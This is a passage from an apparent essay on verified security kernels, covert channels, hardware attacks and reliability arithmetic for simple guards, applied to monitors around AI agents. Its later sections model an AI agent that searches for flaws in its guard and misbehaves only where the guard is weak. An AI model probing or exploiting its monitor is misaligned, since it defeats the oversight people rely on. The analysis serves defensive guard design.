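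Stopping some runs can even create a leak. Suppose a program sends "noon" or "midnight" at random, regardless of the secret bit, so its messages reveal nothing about the bit. If a monitor blocked "noon" whenever the bit was 0 and "midnight" whenever it was 1, every message that got through would reveal the bit.

The two-state monitor avoids the problem by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary. It prevents both programs from sending anything after they read the bit, including the program whose message was harmless. A rule this strict could block most of the work of an AI agent that has to read private files and answer email.

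### Covert channels

The two-state monitor also misses covert channels, which are ways of passing information through something the designers did not intend for communication.

Rushby gives an example with 26 unclassified folders of different sizes. A clerk with Secret clearance may take folders from the Unclassified vault, but may not leave information there. The clerk fetches the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders, in that order. A filing clerk inside the vault who notes the sequence and converts the numbers to letters gets "ENIGMA". A guard in the hallway checked each trip, and all of them were within the rules.

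Spelling out words this way is slow for clerks, but a program that made a thousand such requests a second could pass on a 200,000-letter document in a little over three minutes.

To find covert channels, engineers have to analyse how the system could behave across many runs, and the A1 rating required them to use formal methods for this. Karger and colleagues also designed their kernel to prevent some channels. When a user lowered the classification of a text, the kernel normally required the user to inspect it first. It also rejected any line that ended with a space, because a malicious program could have hidden information in spaces that the user couldn't see.

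### Why the VAX kernel grew

Most of the VAX kernel's 48,785 statements did something other than compare labels. The two layers that managed memory for the simulated machines took 1,550 statements. The printing layer took almost as many, 1,455, because it had to mark each page with the right classification and keep different users' output apart. Logging users in and administering security took 7,206, and a layer containing device drivers took 4,725. Unlike the KSOS developers, Digital's team kept all its trusted processes inside the kernel and covered them in the formal specification, so its count includes code that other projects left out of theirs.

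To keep the total down, the team moved the interpretation of most administrative commands into the untrusted operating systems. A user who typed a command there to delete a protected file then had to press a special key that connected the terminal directly to the kernel. The kernel displayed the action it was about to take and waited for the user to confirm it. A malicious program could alter the command on its way to the kernel, but the user would have a chance to notice.

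Other ways of keeping the kernel small made the system slower or less convenient. The kernel didn't move data between memory and disk to make room for more simulated machines, so all the active ones had to fit in memory at once. Users had to set the size of the kernel's own files in advance. Putting more of the work outside the kernel could slow the system. KVM, an earlier kernel for IBM mainframes, was smaller, but many operations passed through an extra layer of software, and it ran at 10% to 50% of the ordinary system's speed. Karger and colleagues accepted a larger kernel for better performance, though they cautioned that the two sets of measurements were hard to compare.

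The version described in 1990 could connect to networks only through slow terminal lines. Faster connections would have required more trusted code, but without them the system became less useful as more computers came to depend on networks.

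## What a formal proof about a small kernel covers

In July 2009 researchers in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that covered the code of a microkernel, seL4, as well as its design, which was more than the A1 rating had required. Biggs and colleagues later used seL4 as the model for their hypothetical replacement for Linux. It manages memory, schedules programs and passes messages. A program can use a resource, such as a page of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference to that resource. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language (Klein, Derrin and colleagues, 2009).

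### From specification to machine code

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes seL4 at four levels. An abstract specification states what each kernel call does. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code, and the fourth is the machine code that the processor runs. The proofs show that each level refines the one above it, which means that the upper level allows everything the lower level can do.

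To prove refinement, the verifiers define a relation *R*(*a*, *c*), meaning that the abstract state *a* and the concrete state *c* describe the same situation. They then prove the following for every step the code can take:

- If *R*(*a*, *c*) holds and the code can move from *c* to *c*′, then the specification allows a move from *a* to some *a*′ for which *R*(*a*′, *c*′) holds.

If the two levels match when the kernel starts, they match after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

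Suppose the specification says that the kernel keeps a set of the programs that are waiting to run and may pick any of them. The C code keeps them in a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next, and always picks the first one. *R* holds when the list contains exactly the members of the set, each once. If the set is {A, B, C} and the list is B, A, C, the code picks B and leaves the list A, C. The specification allows the kernel to pick B, which leaves the set {A, C}, so *R* still holds.

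This argument fails if another part of the kernel has damaged the list, for instance by making C point back to A. So the verifiers must show that nothing in the kernel ever leaves the list in such a state. They call a fact like this an invariant. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them, and invariants took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. They also say that a drawback of making a microkernel so small is that its parts depend heavily on one another. So although seL4 is short, it is not simple enough for a reader to understand one function at a time.

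A correct C program can still misbehave if the compiler mistranslates it. To check for this, the team used an automatic tool to compare the compiler's output with the C code, function by function. At a moderate optimisation level, the comparison succeeded for every C function in the original proof except those that deal directly with the hardware. At the higher level that the team normally used, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) reported the same kind of result for a 64-bit processor design.

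If the assumptions behind all this hold, the kernel never crashes or loops forever, and no malformed request from a program can subvert it.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Refinement shows that the code follows its specification, but the specification could still permit something dangerous. Klein and colleagues therefore proved further theorems about the abstract specification, and by refinement these also hold for the code.

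The integrity theorem starts from a policy, a diagram of which programs may read, write to or send messages to which others. If the system's capabilities give no program more authority than the policy does, a kernel call can change only what the policy lets the calling program change. For example, if the policy gives a program no way to write to a page of memory, no code the program runs can change that page. A companion theorem shows that programs can't use kernel calls to gain authority beyond the policy.

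Confidentiality is harder because it concerns what a program can learn. Schneider showed that a monitor that watches one run can't enforce it, but a proof can compare two runs. Roughly, the verifiers take two states of the whole system that look the same to program P, and also to the running program if it may send information to P. The states can differ in any other way. The verifiers then prove that after one kernel step from each state, the results still look the same to P.

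The waiting-list specification lets the kernel pick any waiting program, so code that picks program A when a secret bit is 1 and B when it is 0 meets the specification but leaks the bit. Klein and colleagues had to remove such choices from the specification. They also changed the kernel to rotate between isolated groups of programs on a fixed timetable, so that no group could influence when another one ran.

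### The labour and the faults

The effort went on the following tasks, according to Klein and colleagues.

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proofs that the C code meets them | 11 |
| Proof for a faster message path | 0.4 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality, including changes to kernel and specification | 3.4 |
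| Checking the machine code | 2 |

By 2014 the proofs and specifications totaled 480,000 lines, more than fifty for each line of C. The security theorems took comparatively little work because the team could prove them about the abstract specification. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

The first stage of the work led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs. Meanwhile, students using the C version and others who had begun adapting it to a different processor had exposed 16 defects. The proof about the C code then uncovered another 144, bringing the total to about 18 defects per thousand lines. The usual rule of thumb is one to three, and the rate was probably higher here because the code was still new. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the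 specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one, the interrupt hardware returned 255 to mean "no interrupt", but the code checked for zero. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Changes made after the proof took a lot of work to verify if they affected many invariants. Adding one new kind of capability changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. This favours guards whose duties are stable as well as small. AI may reduce the work involved. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes a proof about a small Unix-like teaching system, carried out with AI agents. If proofs took less work, designers could verify larger guards, though someone would still have to check the assumptions.

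### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where a fault could still occur. The table combines its list with the limits in the foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct | The kernel restores the wrong values when it returns to a program |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel begins in a state the proofs don't cover |
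| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The processor uses out-of-date data |
| The hardware matches the model | Heat, tampering or a cosmic ray changes a value in memory |
| Devices don't write to memory on their own | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The user runs a verified configuration | A feature or processor outside the proofs contains a bug |
| No secret leaks through channels missing from the model | A program learns a secret by timing its own memory accesses |

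People review the assembly and start-up code by hand, but the rule of thumb would predict one to five bugs in those 1,540 lines. The assumption about devices comes from the same problem that forced the KSOS developers to trust all their drivers in the 1970s. Hardware can now restrict what a device writes, but none of seL4's verified configurations accounts for that hardware.

The configuration matters because "seL4 is verified" can be true of one machine and false of another. For example, the kernel had long run on 64-bit Arm processors when the seL4 Foundation announced the confidentiality proof for them in 2026. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that inappropriate claims about seL4 could have serious consequences in real systems.

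Users also have to set up the system as the theorem requires. The confidentiality theorem applies only if programs receive no interrupts from devices, so drivers have to repeatedly check each device for events. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that this is a severe restriction for many users. Nobody had proved a weaker version of the theorem that might help users who want only to keep programs out of each other's memory and don't mind leaks through interrupts.

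They also describe a gap in the hardware model. When Murray and others wrote up the confidentiality proof, they warned that two programs might communicate through a part of the processor that the kernel never reads and fails to clear. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor design for which the team had verified seL4. The kernel was not clearing a small piece of state that the processor uses to coordinate access to memory. The theorem was still valid because the hardware model left that state out.

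These theorems also don't cover timing. A separate analysis gave an upper bound of 481 microseconds on the kernel's delay in responding to an interrupt on one test board, while the longest delay the team observed was 95 microseconds. The bound is useful for a guard that has to act in time, but it depends on an accurate timing model of the processor.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in how processors run instructions early. To save time, a processor often runs instructions before determining whether they should run, and discards the results if they should not have. But the discarded work can leave data in the cache, a small fast memory, and a program can detect this because cached data is faster to read.

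Murray and van Oorschot illustrate Spectre with a line of code that reads entry *i* of a list only if *i* is smaller than the list's length. The check is correct, but the processor may predict that it will succeed and read an entry beyond the end of the list, changing a part of the cache that the program should not touch. Someone could have used a model of the cache that omits this prediction to prove that the line affects only the expected parts. The proof would be valid for the model, but its conclusion would be false for real processors.

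Meltdown, an attack that Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues described in a 2018 paper of the same name, let programs read kernel memory that they had no permission to read. The program tries to read a byte of kernel memory and uses the result to choose which of 256 places in its own memory to read next. On an affected processor, both reads can happen before the permission check takes effect. The processor then blocks the program's request and discards the byte, but the chosen place is now in the cache. The program times a read of each of the 256 places and works out the byte from which one is fastest.

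Like many kernels, seL4 kept its own memory within every program's address space and relied on the processor to stop programs reading it. Klein and colleagues had proved, as an invariant, that the kernel's memory was always there. On a processor with the Meltdown flaw, this arrangement lets programs read the kernel's memory. Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, which the 2014 proofs did not cover, and those proofs also explicitly excluded timing channels. The theorems therefore remained correct, but they did not establish confidentiality on computers in general.

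Both flaws let a program read what it shouldn't, so they threaten confidentiality more directly than integrity. Row-hammer attacks threaten both confidentiality and integrity. A program can flip bits in one row of memory cells by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row. The usual model assumes that a cell changes only when something writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot note that an assumption like this is easy to miss because it is built into the model and nobody has to write it down.

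### Searching verified software for bugs

Two studies tested how well proofs hold up by looking for faults in software that had already been proved correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

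One of these compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its machine code behaves as the source program does. The proof did not at the time cover the part that first processes the C program, and Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs there. In one, the compiler evaluated "−1 is less than or equal to 1" as false because it treated −1 as a very large positive number. Two more problems came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. As a result, the compiler produced invalid instructions, which the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected.

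CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the first part. The study used about six years of processor time to test the development version, and CompCert was the only compiler tested in which it found no wrong-code errors. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CompCert compiled only a subset of C and applied fewer optimisations than GCC. But the other compilers had many bugs in their optimisation stages, and none were found in CompCert's. This is probably the best direct evidence that a proof removes faults from the code it covers.

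*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network, for example to keep copies of the same data. All three systems had proofs that they did this correctly, but the study found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it.

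| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols. The linking code was short, but its bugs were serious. In Verdi, a server could lose data if it crashed while replacing its saved snapshot, and an oversized packet could crash it. The faults in the tools were worse in a way, because they could make an incorrect program pass verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

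These were research prototypes, and the 16 bugs are only those that one team found. Still, the pattern is similar to the one in CompCert, and it suggests focusing tests of a verified guard on the linking code. For an AI agent's guard, that means the code that translates the agent's requests into the form the guard checks, and the code that carries out approved requests.

### The Wi-Fi flaw

The three specification bugs were fairly easy to recognise as errors once found. A proved property can also be correct but too narrow. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part.

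In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens broke Wi-Fi encryption without learning the key. The phone installs the key after receiving the third handshake message and confirms this with the fourth. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point resends the third. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the phone reinstall the same key, which resets the counter that the phone uses to vary its encryption from packet to packet.

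The phone then encrypts two different packets with the same stream of bits. If *k* is that stream, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the original packets, and ⊕ means combining them bit by bit (equal bits give 0, different bits give 1), the attacker sees

*c*₁ = *p*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *p*₂ ⊕ *k*.

XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream, leaving *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂. If the attacker can guess the first packet, perhaps because it is a standard network message, they can compute the second.

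The key stayed secret and the identities were genuine, as proved in 2005. The proof did not model when or how often a device installs the key. Windows and Apple's iOS ignored a repeated third message, contrary to the Wi-Fi standard, so this version of the attack did not work against them, although a related one did. They were therefore more secure here than devices that followed the standard exactly.

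### An autopilot under attack

Pike (2016), in *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design*, describes a more practical test. In a US defence research programme, three engineers had eighteen months to build the software for a small unmanned aircraft, including the autopilot, device drivers and encrypted radio link. An experienced red team then had full access to the system, including the source code, to look for vulnerabilities. Pike writes that they "mostly" did not find any.

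Access to the source code makes this a harder test than most products face. For comparison, Pike cites an earlier study in which attackers gained full control of a modern car through every kind of remote connection they tried, usually with a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data. But he doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the red team did find, or how long they looked. Anderson's panel explained in 1972 why a failed attack proves little.

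We also can't tell from the result how much of the benefit came from proofs or from small size, because Pike's team designed new programming languages that rule out buffer overflows and automatically generated the code connecting the components. The same description could produce a version for seL4 or for two other operating systems. Pike says none of his advice requires special expertise in verification. The exercise does show that a small team can remove the most common kinds of flaw from a complete working system on a tight schedule. For many guards, that may be more useful than a deeper proof about one part.

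Pike left one weakness unresolved. The team, like most others in the field, built its software with GNU Make, a tool of about 25,000 lines that nobody had verified. Make is nearly three times the size of seL4, and a fault in it could put the wrong code into the aircraft.

### Amazon's isolation engine

Verified isolation has since moved into large commercial systems. Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. In December 2025, Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component of its hypervisor. InfoQ (2026) reported that it became generally available in June 2026 on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors.

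According to Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, engineers moved the isolation work into a new component small enough to verify, rather than try to verify the existing hypervisor, which also handled device drivers and business rules. The new component, the isolation engine, follows Rushby's idea of a separation kernel. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it no longer has direct access to customers' data. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

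The proof takes 330,000 lines and includes a confidentiality theorem that, like seL4's, compares pairs of states. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", with about 260,000 lines of proof. In 2026 Becker, Chong and colleagues described narrower coverage: the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utilities, and some of the handling of aborted operations. They planned to add the management of attached devices and of virtual interrupts. Until the proof covers these, the component that everyone has to trust includes unproved code, and a mistake in that code could undermine isolation.

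Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the hardware and the compiler are correct. The Rust compiler is a much larger program than the engine. The Rust language does prevent many memory errors, and Amazon also tests the engine extensively. When Amazon released the engine, outsiders could not yet inspect the source code and proofs, though Amazon planned to let them.

Amazon relies on a separate precaution against leaks through shared caches. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that customers never share a processor core's threads or its nearest caches. This is somewhat less efficient, but it is a sensible response to Spectre because it removes the shared resource, so nobody has to predict every way of misusing it.

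Before Amazon's engine, Columbia Engineering (2021) had announced SeKVM, a research hypervisor with a proof of security for virtual machines. The advance is that a verified isolation layer now runs by default on ordinary commercial servers. It keeps customers' machines separate but does not check what a machine does with the access it has. seL4 has the same limit. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) notes that an AI agent entitled to approve invoices can approve a false one.

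### Physical attacks on secure processors

A hypervisor proof is no help against an attacker who has physical possession of the computer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with protected areas meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory and can send a remote user a signed report, called an attestation, as evidence that the expected software is running inside.

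In the autumn of 2025, researchers reported three attacks on such systems, *Battering RAM*, *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*. Each used a device placed between the processor and its memory. The *Battering RAM* device cost about $50, and the others cost around $1,000 or less. The attacks read protected data and, in some cases, extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys could produce a convincing report from a machine with no protection. *TEE.fail* also undermined attestation for Nvidia's protected AI processors.

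Intel and AMD replied that these products were not designed to resist physical attacks. That limit is legitimate for a company that keeps its servers behind locked doors, but it is serious if a guard runs on hardware owned by the party it is supposed to restrain, or if a system relies on reports from other organisations' computers, as the 350-line monitor for AI agents does.

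## Calculating how much risk a simple guard removes

A guard's builders can prove a lot about it and still be unsure that it has no flaw. To calculate how much safer the guard makes a system, they have to express that uncertainty as a number. British nuclear engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s with Sizewell B, a reactor on the east coast of England.

Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either one can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts. The secondary system does much less and is hardwired, so it doesn't depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that nobody could plausibly claim the primary system's software was flawless. The requirement was only that it fail on no more than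 one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the protection should act.

According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the primary and secondary protection systems together had to have a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand, or one in ten million. This was typically 10^-3 for the primary system multiplied by 10^-4 for the secondary, and the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

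Such a calculation can apply only to faults that both systems cover. Hansard (1989) records a minister's written answer that the primary system would protect against all faults, but the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones. With that design, the reactor would depend on the primary system's software alone for protection against the rarest faults.

### Why failure rates don't multiply

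If two protections fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives the rate at which both fail. If each failed on one demand in 1,000, both would fail on one in a million. But in experiments, programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job did not fail independently. One explanation is that some demands are harder than others, so different teams' programs tend to fail on the same ones.

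Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two systems fails at random on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each system fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all demands, or one in 1,000. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all demands, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, give the general formula. Let θ_A(*x*) be the probability that a program developed in the way A was will fail on demand *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the same for B. Then

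P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two systems tend to fail on the same demands. In the example it is 0.000099, which is 99% of the answer. Assessors rarely know this term, and estimating it from tests seems as hard as testing the whole system directly. ONR says that showing a failure probability of 10^-4 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. By the same arithmetic, 10^-7 would take about 46 million.

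*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports an official study group's conclusion that claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence between software systems "are not believable". The group was set up after Sizewell B's licensing had shown how hard such claims were to justify. ONR still regards the matter as an open question. The best figure it accepts for any single computer-based safety system is 10^-4. If a plant needs more protection, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware.

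### The four cases

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply the two systems' probabilities after all, by asking how often the complex system, A, fails and whether the simple system, B, could ever fail. They call B "perfect" if it would never fail in operation, however long it ran. This is a stronger property than meeting a specification, because the specification may be wrong. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so assessors give it a probability of imperfection.

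On any demand, there are four cases.

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe, because B acts | Assume harm |

An imperfect B would probably still handle many of the demands on which A fails. Littlewood and Rushby ignore this and assume that a flawed B fails whenever A does. The assumption is pessimistic, but it means that nobody has to estimate how often a flawed B fails or which demands it fails on. Writing PA for the probability that A fails on a demand and PB for the probability that B is imperfect, they get

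P(harm) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × PB = PA × PB.

The last step works because B either had a flaw or didn't from the time it was built, before this demand arose. If A fails, the demand is probably hard, which makes B more likely to fail too. But if PA and PB are already known, A's failure doesn't make B more likely to have a flaw somewhere.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, illustrate this with two urns. Each ball in the first urn represents a demand that could arise, and is black if A fails on that demand. Each ball in the second represents a program that B's developers might have written, and is black if that program is flawed. One ball is drawn from each urn. The system is in danger only if both are black, and the two draws are independent.

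### Common causes and claim limits

In practice assessors don't know PA and PB, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the reactor well, so that PA = 0.0002 and PB = 0.002, or badly, so that PA = 0.0018 and PB = 0.018. Multiplying the average PA, 0.001, by the average PB, 0.01, gives 10^-5, but the average of the two possible products is 1.64 × 10^-5.

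Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that A and B share some fault, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. They assume that if there is such a fault, the whole system is certain to fail. They then treat the remaining doubts as independent, which gives

P(harm) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB ≤ C + PA × PB.

Their example uses C = 10^-5, PA = 10^-3 and PB = 10^-2:

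10^-5 + 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 2 × 10^-5, or one demand in 50,000.

The evidence for these three numbers varies a lot in quality. Testers can measure PA down to about 10^-4 if the tests resemble real demands. Assessors judge PB from proofs, reviews, tests and the simplicity of the design. Littlewood and Rushby think values from 10^-2 to 10^-4 are credible, but admit that they "have little idea" what assessors would choose. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider C the hardest to estimate, because people are bad at judging dependence and there is usually little evidence about it.

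The figure for C comes from claim limits, which are the lowest failure probabilities that assessors will accept, however good the evidence looks. UK assessors commonly set the limit at about 10^-4 or 10^-5 for a whole system, and guidance for the nuclear industry gives 10^-5 for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby say a value as low as 10^-7 might be plausible for common causes alone, but they use the higher figure so that C also covers any remaining connection between the assessors' doubts about A and B.

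A guard's simplicity affects the result of this formula mainly through PB, and the table shows how soon lowering PB stops helping when C and PA stay the same.

| PB | PA × PB | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no credit for B) | 10^-3 | 1.01 × 10^-3 |
| 10^-1 | 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-2 | 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-4 | 10^-7 | 1.01 × 10^-5 |

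A simple backup with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed lowers the bound about fiftyfold. Making that chance a hundred times smaller only halves the bound again. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* likewise treat common causes, rather than the number of copies, as the limit on the overall reliability of redundant protections.

Sizewell B's target of 10^-7 was a hundred times lower than this value of C, so the argument can't support it. Zhao and colleagues mention a stronger claim of 10^-9 for the combined safety systems of a later design, the UK EPR. According to ONR documents, the regulator wanted that reactor's designers to justify revised figures for each system and for the combination, and to show that an added backup was sufficiently different from the computer-based systems.

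Littlewood and Rushby interpret the limit in two ways: either people should distrust claims of extremely high reliability, or the formula is too crude because C combines real common faults with uncertainty about how the assessors' doubts are related. The first interpretation seems safer for guards around AI systems, since engineers have much less experience of what such a guard might have in common with the system it monitors.

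### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo looked for a way to avoid estimating C. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that PA is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that PB is below 10^-4. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong can't exceed 5% + 10% = 15%, however the doubts are related. So the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8.

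The rule puts no limit on the failure probability in the other 15%, so assessors who want one overall figure have to allow for the worst case there. Littlewood and Povyakalo give the example of an assessor who is 95% confident that PA is below 10^-5 and 95% confident that PB is below 10^-2. The overall bound is about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands, because the assessor has not ruled out a 5% chance that A always fails and B is certainly flawed.

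They also prove a tighter bound for assessors who can rule out the worst values. If the same assessor were certain that PA was below 10^-3 and PB below 10^-1, the bound would be about 5 × 10^-6, roughly ten thousand times lower. These limits can be modest, but the assessor has to be certain of them.

Perfection itself is also hard to support with tests, because a long run without failures is what one would expect both from a perfect system and from one that fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore use "quasi-perfect", meaning that B's failure probability is below some small number ε. For a reactor with about two demands a year for 50 years, ε = 10^-4 would give a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. The bound then becomes

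P(harm) ≤ ε × (1 − PB) + PA × PB.

With ε = 10^-4 and the earlier values of PA and PB, the new term is about ten times as large as the old one. So even if B would probably never fail in the reactor's lifetime, it is still not good enough to support the original claim.

### When the guarded system looks for a flaw

At Sizewell B the simple system backs up another protection. A guard around an AI agent more often watches the system that could cause the harm. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this arrangement too, with A as the working system and B as a monitor that raises an alarm when A does something unsafe. The rate of undetected failures is at most

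M + F × PB,

where F is the rate at which A does something unsafe and M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the two share, such as a sensor. If an agent took a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours on average, and its monitor had a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, dangerous actions would get past the monitor at most once in 100,000 hours, plus M. Littlewood and Rushby think good design can keep M small, although they describe a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 as essentially a common-cause failure.

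This model works only if A's failures are unrelated to B's flaws. Some people reject even the simpler idea that software failures have a probability. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to using statistics meant for random hardware failures on software. A flawed program does fail every time it receives the triggering input. The usual answer is that the probability describes how often such an input turns up in normal operation. That answer is reasonable for a reactor, which doesn't choose its own faults, but a capable AI agent may choose its actions with the guard in mind, which could make its failures depend on the guard's flaws.

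The four cases can be extended to cover this. Suppose an agent looks for a flaw in its guard and misbehaves only if it finds one. Let *s* be the probability that it finds a flaw if there is one. Then

P(A misbehaves | B is perfect) = 0 and P(A misbehaves | B is imperfect) = *s*,

so P(harm) = *s* × PB, which is at most PB.

PA no longer appears in the bound, which is 1 in 100 when PB = 10^-2. Including C raises it only to about 1.001 in 100, which is about 500 times the original 2 × 10^-5. An agent's good record doesn't lower the bound, because an agent that has behaved well on a million tasks may not have found a flaw yet. The guard fails to stop the agent whenever it does misbehave, but the guard still has value because in the other 99 cases out of 100 the agent finds nothing to exploit and never misbehaves.

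The assumption that a flawed B fails whenever A does is very pessimistic for accidental failures, but it fairly describes an agent that acts only where the guard is weak. The table leaves out C and uses PA = 10^-3 and PB = 10^-2.

| How A goes wrong | What a flawed guard misses | Probability of harm per task |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | One in 1,000 of A's failures | 10^-8 |
| By accident | All of A's failures | 10^-5 |
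| After a search that succeeds half the time | Whatever A attempts | 5 × 10^-3 |
| After a search that always succeeds | Whatever A attempts | 10^-2 |

An agent can also keep exploiting a flaw until someone repairs it. On these figures, a thousand tasks would lead to an average of at most 0.01 harmful events if the agent failed by accident, but up to 10 if it could find and reuse a flaw from the start. The gap is smaller for the chance of at least one harmful event. Even with accidental failures, that chance could be as high as 0.6% over a thousand tasks if a flawed guard missed everything.

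Designers may think it unlikely that their agent would search for flaws. If *q* is the probability that it would, and *q* doesn't depend on whether the guard has a flaw, the bound becomes roughly

C + PA × PB + *q* × PB.

With *q* = 1%, this comes to 1.2 × 10^-4, six times the original figure. The search term is smaller than the accident term only if *q* is less than PA. So a designer who wants to keep using the original calculation has to argue that the probability of the agent looking for a way round its guard is less than 1 in 1,000. The guard's simplicity provides no evidence for this claim, which is about the agent.

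Simplicity is still worth more here than in the accidental case, because lowering PB from 10^-2 to 10^-4 reduces the risk a hundredfold instead of halving it. But PB has to account for every flaw the agent could use, including flaws in the guard's surroundings and flaws that a proof leaves out. Designers can also try to lower *s*, for example by hiding the guard's code from the agent or by stopping the agent at the first sign of probing.

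### Sha's formula for complexity and effort

Sha, whose sorting example appeared earlier, asked whether developers with a fixed budget should build several different versions of a program, hoping they wouldn't all fail together, or put all the effort into one. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, list Sha's three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, not all bugs are equal, and all budgets are finite. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* explains the second postulate by saying that developers fix the obvious bugs quickly, but the last few are much harder to find.

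A formula that fits the postulates is

R = e^(−*kLt*/E).

R is the probability that the program runs for time *t* without failing, L is its logical complexity, E is the effort spent on the program, and *k* is a constant. Sha writes C for complexity, but C already stands for a common cause here. The failure rate is *k*L/E, so halving the complexity lowers it as much as doubling the effort does.

Suppose spending the whole budget on one complex version makes *kLt*/E equal to 0.1. The formula then gives these results for different ways of spending it.

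| How the team spends the budget | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One complex version | 9.5% |
| Three complex versions that vote, with the majority deciding | 16.7% |
| Three complex versions, tried in turn until one passes a perfect check | 1.7% |
| Half on a complex version and half on a backup a tenth as complex, with a perfect check | 0.4% |

Voting makes things worse because each version gets only a third of the effort. The simple backup does best because, even with half the effort, its chance of failing is only 2%, compared with 18% for the complex version.

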